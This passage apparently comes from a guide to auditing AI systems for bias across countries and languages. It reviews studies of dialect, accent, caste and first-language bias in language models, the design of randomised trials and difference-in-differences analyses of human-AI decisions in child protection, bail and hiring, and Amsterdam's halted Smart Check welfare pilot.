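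*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) examined scores instead of conversations. The researchers changed the names in transcripts of Indian job interviews to suggest a different caste, gender or region, and found no significant effect on the ratings from GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Caste is explicit in a conversation about it, but a surname only hints at it, and a model may not make the connection. Rao and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

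Their larger finding was that the models scored Indian job seekers lower than those from the UK and Ireland on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling. The researchers recorded video interviews with 100 people from each group, asked everyone five questions, and replaced names and places in the transcripts with neutral labels. The models then rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on the four qualities. Vocabulary, sentence length and readability influenced the scores, but a gap remained after the researchers controlled for these features.

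The samples differ in ways that could explain part of the gap in scores. The Indian candidates were all students aged 18 to 23 at one university, whereas half of the other sample was 30 or older and only 64 were students. Someone with ten years of work experience usually has more to say about leadership. The researchers transcribed the interviews with a version of Whisper, which may have made more mistakes with Indian accents. The study therefore can't show that the models would score an Indian answer lower than an equally good British one. Asking recruiters from both countries to rate the same anonymous transcripts would help settle that.

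A speaker's appearance can also affect a model's judgments differently from place to place. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues paired identical recordings of native speakers with different faces and asked models to judge the speakers' language skills. The faces influenced the judgments differently in English and Korean settings. A company that had tested its interview software only in English would need to repeat the test before using the software in Seoul.

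### Dialect and first language

People have long judged strangers by their speech. *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes* describes phone tests in which US landlords refused viewings to minority callers far more often than to white callers. Researchers now run similar tests on language models by giving them the same content in two dialects.

Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji won a best paper award for such a study at the 2026 conference on AI, ethics and society, whose proceedings were published by AAAI (2026). According to Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They gave these to ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download,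 and measured how strongly each model linked the speaker with words such as "reliable" or "shady". They presented the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate to see whether bias changes as the relationship becomes closer.

The two Nigerian varieties make the design more informative than that of earlier studies, which mostly compared Standard American English with African American English. Those dialects differ in both their speakers' race and their prestige. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin differ in prestige while the speakers' nationality stays the same. If a model rates only the pidgin lower, prejudice against Black speakers in general is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

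The study found that models associate dialects with different stereotypes. It produced over half a million scores, but all of them came from the same 260 groups of sentences. Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that the bias lies in the probabilities a model assigns to words, and that ordinary tests of its written answers would miss it. This is a good reason to examine the probabilities when the tester has access to them. However, they don't show how often the bias changes a decision. A model may assign "reliable" a slightly lower probability for one rental applicant than for another and still recommend both, so a landlord would need to test the recommendations as well.

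*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) paired sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, with their equivalents in standard German. The study tested ten models, according to the University of Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects*. All of them linked dialect speakers with negative adjectives and reproduced that bias when choosing between people. Telling a model that someone speaks a dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in the dialect. Earlier research had found little bias when a prompt named a demographic group, so a tester who relied on it might have left out the condition that produced more bias against German dialect speakers.

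Lukk found that ranking people side by side could change a model's bias, and side-by-side comparison can also affect dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated tweets in standard and African American English, first one at a time and then in pairs with the same meaning, and showed stronger bias when rating the pairs.

A writer's first language can affect the score a model gives an essay, even when every essay is in English. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) used an open-weight model to score essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Human markers had already sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to German, French, Italian and Spanish speakers than to Japanese, Korean and Chinese speakers.

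The model's lower scores for East Asian writers made its accuracy misleading. It looked more accurate for them than for European writers on weak essays, and less accurate on strong ones. Of 500 low-band essays by East Asian writers, it put 330 in the low band, 170 in the medium band and none in the high band. A language school that checked accuracy only among beginners could conclude that the model favoured East Asian students. However, the bands are broad, so European writers may have been somewhat better within each one. Comparing essays with the same detailed human score would show how much of the gap in scores remains.

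### Accent

Models that take spoken input can respond to a speaker's accent as well as the words. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) put questions to three such models in six accents and had another language model compare the advice they gave, with people checking a sample of its judgements. Answers to the Eastern European accent won 31.6% of comparisons and lost to those for every other accent. The answers tied in 88% of comparisons for respectfulness. The models were about equally polite to everyone but gave some speakers less helpful advice, which a review of complaints about rudeness would not reveal.

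The size of the gap depended heavily on the model. On a five-point helpfulness scale, the highest- and lowest-scoring accents differed by 0.59 points with LFM2-Audio and 0.14 with Qwen3-Omni.

Other results are more reassuring. *RedVox* (2026) graded the safety and fairness of eight speech models' answers. Six gave significantly worse answers to non-native English speakers, but the effect was negligible for most models (a correlation below 0.1). *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models and found them fairly robust to demographic factors, though very sensitive to the language of the question and the order of the answer options. These studies suggest that accent has a small effect on many tasks and a larger one on some. *VIBE* found the least accent bias when models reviewed job candidates and the most when they gave advice (average scores of about 2 and 8 on its scale).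 A good result in a hiring test is therefore poor evidence about accent bias in a spoken health adviser.

### Who writes the tests

Most methods for finding bias come from a few countries. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 692 papers on AI bias from 52 countries. US institutions led 337 of them (48.7%), while institutions in China led 51, those in the UK 47 and those in India 20. The US share was highest, at 58.3%, in general work on fairness, which supplies many of the definitions and benchmarks that specialists in medicine or hiring adopt.

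These figures show who sets the methods, but they aren't evidence that the methods fail elsewhere. Shrestha and colleagues raise poor transfer as a concern without testing it. Their searches covered large international databases and one leading conference, so they may have missed work published in local journals or languages. Influence is also less concentrated than output. Papers with US authors had a median of 13 citations, compared with 21 for papers with Canadian authors and 19 for those with Austrian authors.

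The formula for a false positive rate works in any country, but a list of groups, a set of names or a rule about acceptable behaviour may not work outside the place where it was developed. Shrestha and colleagues give the example of direct eye contact, which often suggests confidence in Western countries but can seem disrespectful in Japan. A video interview tool that rewards eye contact could pass an American bias test and still mark down a Japanese candidate who avoids it out of politeness.

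### Local tests and common standards

These differences are a reason to build tests locally, since someone from outside might not even choose the right language. *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?*, by Doğruöz, Shode and Aremu, compares Naija, which about 120 million people speak, with the West African Pidgin English that the BBC uses for its news. The two differ in vocabulary and word order, and neither represents the other. A hospital that tested its assistant on BBC articles might learn little about how well it works for patients who speak Naija.

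Local tests are often small, and they make products harder to compare. A local team may also share local prejudices. If everyone reviewing a test for caste bias comes from a dominant caste, they may see nothing wrong with an answer that a Dalit reviewer (from the group formerly called "untouchable") would find degrading. A government or company could also build an easy test and call it culturally appropriate.

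Putting local material into a common test avoids some of these problems. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* covers more than 100 African accents of English in over ten countries and seven fields, including medicine, law and finance. Separating the fields was useful because language models that process speech handled accents better but struggled with specialised names. A hospital should therefore check whether drug names are transcribed correctly. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, ausyeternal and colleagues, November 2026) announced that two varieties had been added to a public ranking of speech recognisers. Buyers in Cairo or Lagos can now compare products on speech closer to their own.

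Scores from the same method may not be comparable across languages. Many tests now rely on a language model to grade answers. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gave eight such graders identical content in different languages and found that scores shifted with the language, by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Languages with less training text tended to get higher scores. A chatbot could therefore seem to serve speakers of a small language well because the grader is lenient in that language. People who speak the language need to grade at least a sample of the answers.

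Shared core tests with local additions, as suggested for triage vendors, would probably work for other languages and countries too. If the shared and local results disagree, the local result should take priority, provided that outsiders can inspect the cases and see who marked them.

### Carrying out a local check

The hospital in Lagos should begin by translating the concepts as well as the words. The first hospital mainly compared patients who needed an interpreter with those who didn't. In Lagos, a nurse and a patient may speak Naija together without needing an interpreter, but a symptom can still be lost when the nurse writes the note in standard English. The matching concept is therefore a difference between the language the patient spoke and the language of the note. To check a translated question, the team can ask a few patients to explain it in their own words, which often reveals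 problems that a dictionary wouldn't.

The hospital then recruits local reviewers, including triage nurses, speakers of each main language and people from low-status groups. They decide which categories matter, check the test cases for anything unnatural, and judge independently which patients were urgent. The hospital should pay them and let them add groups that the first hospital never considered, such as patients who can't pay a deposit.

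The next step is to estimate the base rate. If the reviewers judge the records of 300 patients chosen at random and find that 10% were urgent, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. The estimate should also cover patients who left before anyone saw them, as far as the hospital can trace them.

The retest needs more data than this. If the assistant gives about 20% of urgent patients too low a level, measuring the gap between two groups to within seven percentage points takes about 250 urgent patients in each group. If 10% of patients are urgent, the hospital would have to review the records of about 2,500 patients per group. A matched test can give a result sooner. Local nurses would write up the same 200 urgent cases twice, once from an account in standard English and once from one in Naija, and the hospital would compare the levels the assistant assigned.

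Reviewers can also use the result to decide what to change. If the assistant's error rates are unchanged but a larger share of its urgent flags is wrong, the mix of patients has probably changed, and a new threshold or a second check by a nurse may be enough. If it now gives wrong ratings to patients with the same age, symptoms and measurements as those it rated correctly before, the inputs probably mean something different, and it needs retraining on local records. If the gap appears only in a group that the reviewers added, the first hospital should look for that group among its own patients.

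## Measuring how decisions change when people use the system

The tests so far, at both hospitals, compare the levels the assistant suggests. But how long patients wait depends on the level the nurse sets, and the disparity in those final levels can be larger or smaller than the disparity in the suggestions.

Suppose the assistant suggests too low a level for 20% of urgent patients, whether or not they need an interpreter. Nurses correct 75% of these errors when they can question the patient directly, but only 50% when they have to do it by telephone. They also wrongly lower 2% of the suggestions that were high enough. If m is the share of suggestions that are too low, a the share of those that nurses accept, and d the share of adequate suggestions that they lower, then:

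final undertriage = m × a + (1 − m) × d

For patients who don't need an interpreter, this is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 6.6%. For those who do, it is 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 11.6%. The department therefore has an undertriage gap of five percentage points even though the assistant has none. If the assistant did have a gap, nurses could shrink it by checking interpreted cases more carefully than others. The formula also leaves out changes in nurses' attention. A nurse who sees a low-urgency suggestion may stop asking questions, and then nobody records the symptom that would have shown the suggestion was wrong.

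### Choosing the comparison

An examiner can compare people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Each pairing answers a different question.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| People with the model against people alone | What changes when the organisation introduces the system? |
| Model alone against people alone | What would change if the system replaced people? |
| People with the model against the model alone | What does human discretion add or take away? |
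| People given a recommendation against people given only a score | What does the form of the output change? |

The hospital mainly needs the first comparison, because it doesn't plan to remove the nurses. The last comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), which points out that the same prediction can support many different recommendations.

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared recruiters working alone, a model working alone, and recruiters using the model at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Before searching the CV database, recruiters there see a list of 100 candidates chosen by the model, but they can ignore the list. Using data from 58,765 jobs over 27 months, the researchers divided women's chance of being contacted by men's, so that 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.81 when recruiters ignored the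 list and 0.85 when they used it. It would have been 0.70 if the portal had contacted the candidates at the top of the model's list. Someone who tested only the model would therefore have expected it to make recruitment less balanced.

However, recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the job's difficulty and industry. The model's own lists were slightly more balanced for those jobs (0.71), so the jobs already differed somewhat. The ratio also compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database, qualified or not, so we can't use it to tell how much of the gap is unwarranted.

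### Running a randomised trial

A randomised trial avoids the first of these problems by choosing at random where people use the system. The groups are then alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the system.

The hospital must first decide what to randomise. Showing the assistant's suggestions for a random half of patients gives the most precise result for a given number of patients. But a nurse who learns from the suggestions may treat the other half differently too, which would hide some of the effect. Patients also share a queue, so if the assistant moves one person forward, someone in the comparison group may wait longer, and the assistant will look better than it is. Randomising whole days would reduce the queue problem, though nurses would still carry habits from one day to the next. Randomising hospitals would largely prevent both problems but requires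 many hospitals.

Larger units also cost precision, because patients seen on the same day have the same staff and the same crowding. The required sample grows by a factor of roughly:

1 + (k − 1) × r

Here k is the number of patients per unit and r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that is due to differences between units. With 20 urgent patients a day and an r of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the trial would need almost twice as many patients.

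The analysis should compare cases by whether staff were given access to the system, even if they didn't always use it. If nurses consult the assistant mainly about difficult patients, comparing cases with and without a consultation would make the assistant look harmful.

Small groups need particular care, because the trial has to measure a change in a gap. Suppose the hospital randomises individual patients for six months. It will see about 540 urgent patients who need an interpreter and 3,060 who don't, and half of each will be in each arm. If undertriage is about 20% throughout, the margin of error on the change in the gap is:

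1.96 × √(0.16/270 + 0.16/270 + 0.16/1,530 + 0.16/1,530) = 7.3 percentage points

Doubling the number of patients who need an interpreter would reduce this to 5.5 points, while doubling the number who don't would reduce it only to 7.0. The hospital would therefore gain more by finding a partner that serves many patients who need interpreters.

### A trial in child protection

When somebody in a large Colorado county reports suspected child abuse, a team of about five social workers usually decides whether to send an investigator. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested a tool that shows the team a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score reflects the child's estimated chance of entering foster care within two years, based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency. It does not take into account race, ethnicity or the new allegation.

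The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. The researchers randomly assigned households to groups that determined whether teams could see their scores, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Otherwise, teams would eventually have seen scores for many families in the comparison group, since children averaged 2.2 reports during the trial. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, because an agency's own records depend partly on whom it chooses to investigate.

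Access to the tool didn't change the overall share of children investigated, which was about 30%. But children in the tool group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068), and an index of six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). All six were lower in the tool group, though none of the differences was significant at the 5% level on its own. The researchers had specified the six measures in advance, but not the index. The result is encouraging, but another trial could easily find a smaller effect.

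The improvement seems to have come from choosing different families to investigate. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, those whose team had seen the score suffered less harm later. When investigators did visit, they found injuries in about 11% of children in the tool group, compared with 6% in the other group. Yet teams that saw the score didn't investigate more children with high scores. The agency had recently investigated many of these children, and under state law a worrying history alone doesn't justify a visit. The teams' notes suggest that the score changed what they discussed. With the tool, they more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words that separate new events from old ones.

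An earlier version of the paper reported that teams with the tool became less likely to investigate high-risk families. Grimon and Mills have withdrawn this finding. The earlier sample included 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody consulted the tool. When these children are excluded, teams with and without the tool investigate at nearly the same rate at every score.

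The effect on racial disparities is large but uncertain. Among children with below-median scores in the comparison group, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children. When teams could see the score, the rates were similar. But the sample had only 170 Black children, and dividing them by score and trial group left as few as 23 in a subgroup. For 23 unrelated children and a rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 20 points, and it is wider here because siblings share a decision. Gaps in later harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed, but these changes could be due to chance.

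No team was allowed to follow the tool blindly, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under that rule, the agency would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the tool. Children's health was better when workers used the tool than under a best-case estimate for the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

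A newer trial had a different effect on high-risk cases. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to a score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest risk, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. They found no evidence that access to the score widened racial disparities. But Grimon and Mills warn that repeat reports are a noisy measure of harm, because they depend on who happens to be watching the family.

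### Difference-in-differences

Many organisations introduce a system everywhere at once, which leaves nothing to randomise. An examiner can still use difference-in-differences, which compares the gap between two groups before and after a change. If an employer interviews 50% of male and 40% of female applicants before it buys a ranking tool, and 47% and 41% afterwards, the gap has narrowed from 10 percentage points to 6.

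change in the gap = (47 − 41) − (50 − 40) = −4 percentage points

Attributing the four points to the tool assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed at ten. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the tool, but data from earlier years can help check the assumption. If the gap was about ten points in each of the three previous years, the assumption is plausible. If it was 14, then 12, then 10, it was already falling by two points a year and would probably have reached eight anyway, so the tool accounts for only two of the four points.

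Even if the gap was steady before the tool was introduced, something else may have changed at the same time, such as a new campaign to recruit women. The employer can check for this by comparing the results with those of a branch that doesn't use the tool. If that branch's gap fell by three points over the same period, the tool's effect is closer to one point than four. A four-point fall could also be due to chance, because with 1,000 applicants in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the change is 6.1 points. The employer would need about 2,400 applicants in each group to bring the margin below four.

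The same method works when only one group is exposed to the system. In Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, a technical fault provided the comparison. A county in the western United States could display a child protection score in its morning meetings but not in the afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, the researchers compared how decisions changed in the two sessions. Morning teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the remaining cases down a less intrusive track. The effects were small and faded over time. The researchers describe mixed results elsewhere, from smaller racial gaps with a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to closer surveillance of poor families. (Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial, so research by people with no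 connection to these tools would be especially useful.)

### Risk scores in the courts

Kentucky has used formal scores to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011, it began to recommend that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright compared the change in these cases with the change in high-risk cases, which got no such recommendation but had followed a similar trend until then. After the recommendations began, judges waived money bail about 50% more often in low- and moderate-risk cases.

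The recommendation caused only part of this change, because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk prediction, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already used the prediction in about 80% of cases. With the remaining cases accounted for, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off for high risk.

A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) gives a less impressive figure for the same reform. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. An examiner who looked only at bail terms could overestimate how many more people left jail, because some defendants who owed money bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

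Neither figure shows which defendants benefited. Grimon and Mills cite Albright (2019) as evidence that people override recommendations in ways that reinforce existing biases. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found a related problem at a later stage, the sentencing of people convicted of felonies in Virginia. Judges responded to the risk scores but systematically departed from the recommendations, and the researchers detected no gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. The abstract of a talk on the study (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, 2021) reports racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them. Discretion may have helped to narrow disparities in the Colorado trial, but in these courts it left them in place or added to them.

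A judge who departs from a score isn't necessarily making a mistake, however. Stevenson and Doleac think the pattern suggests that judges had other objectives, which is unsurprising because there are many reasons for a sentence besides the risk of another crime.

### When the advice is biased

Field studies rarely show how people respond to advice that is known to be biased, because no employer would knowingly supply it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, created such advice for an online experiment with 528 people in the United States. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to choose two white candidates and one from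 the other group, or the reverse.

Participants first chose without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations. The researchers based the moderate bias towards white candidates on tests of real language models, and reversed it for comparison. These are the estimates for well-paid jobs:

| Simulated advice | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant chose two white candidates |
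|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI's preferences almost exactly when its bias was moderate, and resisted only slightly when it was severe. Even people who said afterwards that the recommendations were poor or unimportant had often followed them, so if recruiters said in a survey that they didn't rely on the software, that would be weak evidence.

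The design probably encouraged agreement. The four candidates were equally good, so accepting the advice was a quick way to break the tie and had no downside for the participant. In real recruitment, a clearly stronger candidate might prompt more people to overrule the software. Participants were also not choosing their own colleagues, and many had little experience of hiring.

In an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, participants largely ignored the AI's advice, according to the EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission body behind the project. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that the professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that the fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it. Giving a person the final decision is therefore a weak safeguard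 if that person has no way of noticing the bias.

### What makes discretion help or harm

The results in Colorado were probably better partly because the workers had information that the tool lacked. They could combine the new allegation with the score, which they knew summarised only the past. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases, such as those in which the team noted uncertainty. Wilson's participants had only a set of similar résumés, which gave them little basis for disagreeing. A triage nurse can see that a patient is sweating or struggling to breathe, but this helps only if the nurse looks at the patient as well as the screen.

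Incentives may explain more of the judges' behaviour. A judge may face public blame if a released defendant commits a crime, but few people notice a defendant who was kept in jail needlessly. Albright argues that a recommendation to release shifts some of that blame to whoever designed it, making leniency less risky for the judge. The triage assistant's software gives nurses an incentive to agree with it, because they must type a reason whenever they disagree. If disagreeing takes longer when a patient needs an interpreter, nurses may accept more errors for those patients.

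The time people have to decide may also matter. When Danish recruiters searched without the model, the ratio of women to men was 0.69 among the candidates they viewed and 0.81 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute the difference to closer scrutiny, but this is only suggestive because the recruiters' time wasn't varied. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone four minutes, so their experiment can't show whether more time would have reduced the influence of the advice.

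The form of the output is easier to test, and the Kentucky results suggest that it is worth testing separately. The hospital could randomly vary whether the assistant's suggestion appears before or after the nurse enters a level. If the undertriage gap is smaller when nurses enter a level first, the hospital can reduce the gap by showing the suggestion later, without retraining the model.

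## Running a pilot and repeating the tests

A trial at the hospital would expose patients to any faults that the earlier tests missed. A pilot limits this exposure by using the system on real cases for a short time, with an agreed way to stop. Amsterdam ran an unusually well-documented pilot of Smart Check, a model it built to choose which welfare applications investigators should examine. The city consulted experts, tested the model for bias and corrected what it found, but a different bias appeared in the pilot.

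### What Amsterdam built

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the initial screening from caseworkers. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

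The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Unlike Rotterdam's model, it did not use sex or age, and its developers avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

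The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in these data. First, the label "investigation-worthy" depended on subjective judgement, so the model could learn caseworkers' prejudices. Second, more than half of the training cases had that label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

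### The test without consequences

In a "pre-pilot", the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged) | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
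| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

The first two measures multiply to give the third:

false positive share = selection rate × false discovery rate

Multiplying the share of applicants flagged by the share of those flags that were wrong gives the share of applicants who faced a needless investigation. This was 0.5304 × 0.3333 = 0.1768 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.3458 × 0.3960 = 0.137 for Dutch applicants. Flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, but a larger share of non-Dutch applicants faced a needless investigation because the model flagged them much more often.

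The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But among people whose applications were in order, they were 70% more likely to be flagged (a false positive rate of 43.88% against 25.86%). The two results differ because a different proportion of each group's applications was worth investigating (the base rate). Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group with nothing to investigate, 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones, so the base rates in these data were about 60% and 47%. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled some non-Dutch applications as worth investigating, the true false positive share for that group would be higher.

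The pre-pilot also showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

### Correcting the model

The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which makes some cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 500 non-Western and 500 Western applicants, and caseworkers labelled 300 of the non-Western applicants and 200 of the Western ones as worth investigating. If the label had nothing to do with nationality, each group would have 250. A common form of reweighting therefore counts each of the 300 as 250/300, or 0.83 of a case, and each of the 200 as 250/200, or 1.25 cases. Among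 applications that were in order, it counts non-Western ones for more and Western ones for less. Both groups then have the same base rate in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to rely on inputs that correlate with nationality.

Amsterdam shifted its weights in this direction. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that this got worse after the reweighting. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average but still discriminate against migrant women.

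The gap in the false discovery rate also grew, and Lighthouse Reports concluded that reducing bias by one definition "will always" increase it by another. This overstates the fairness impossibility theorem, which rules out exact equality on all the measures but not improvement on all of them. Suppose a better model wrongly flagged 60 fewer of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 50 fewer of every 1,000 Dutch ones, and changed nothing else. Every gap in the table would shrink:

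| Gap between the groups | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 17.5 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.6 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 12.6 points |

Reweighting is more likely to involve a trade-off because it gives the model no new information about who has made a mistake. Developers who report a trade-off should therefore say whether better inputs or labels could have reduced it.

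### What happened in the live pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the city's own entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. An investigator first checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, a second investigator carried out the investigation, and an employee of another department made the final decision.

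The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were barely more likely to find a problem. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot.

The journalists' two accounts conflict on whether the city kept a comparison group. The Pulitzer Center's article says a human reviewed every application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports' description of its methods says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. Investigators did check the flagged applications, but the judgment of someone who already knows about a flag can't show what a caseworker would have done without the model.

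### Why the bias may have changed direction

The threshold is the most likely reason for the extra investigations. The developers had set it using data in which about half the cases deserved investigation, and raising it would have reduced the number of flags.

The lower base rate among ordinary applicants doesn't explain the reversal by itself. Suppose the reweighted model had a false positive share of 15% for both groups when the base rates were 60% and 47%. Its false positive rates would have been 37.5% for non-Dutch applicants and 28.3% for Dutch ones. If the base rate fell to 7% in both groups and the false positive rates stayed the same, the false positive shares would be about 35% and 26%. Non-Dutch applicants would be worse off, which is the opposite of what happened.

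People who applied in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those who applied in 2021. For example, if more Dutch applicants had several registered addresses, the model might have flagged more of them even though their applications were in order.

The labels may have changed too. In the pre-pilot, an investigator's verdict had no effect on anybody, but in the pilot it could lead to a home visit or a rejection. If investigators became more willing to clear Dutch applicants, the model would have looked biased against this group, because each cleared applicant counts as a wrong flag.

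Chance could also account for part of the change. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a ratio of 1.22. The gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.1. If it wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, the ratio would be the same, but the gap would be 4.4 points, with a margin of 4.1. A finding that women are 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged could therefore be noise or a fairly clear difference, so a report should always give the counts as well as the ratio.

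The city can use error rates to test for chance, but not to separate a change in applicants from a change in investigators, because both changed at the same time. To separate them, the city would need several investigators to judge a mix of old and new files without knowing each application's date or model score. Knowing how closely the earlier results could be reproduced would also help. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and that some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain.

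### Two views of the decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model didn't discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. In the example with 10% and 12.2%, a year at the pilot's pace would have produced about 6,400 applications and halved the margin of error to 1.5 points, enough to show whether the gap was real. But it would have meant a year of extra investigations by a model that already found too little.

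Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping the pilot was also a decision in favour of the caseworkers, who were biased according to the city's own analysis. The pilot's results didn't justify keeping the model, but dropping it didn't make the old process fair.

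The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents people on welfare, had opposed the project long before there were any results. The city first presented its plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. In response to the council's comments, the developers used fewer variables and dropped age, but the council ended its involvement after about six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway. Openresearch.amsterdam's summary *Slimme Check* (2024) mentions the council's "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, but not its request that the city stop.

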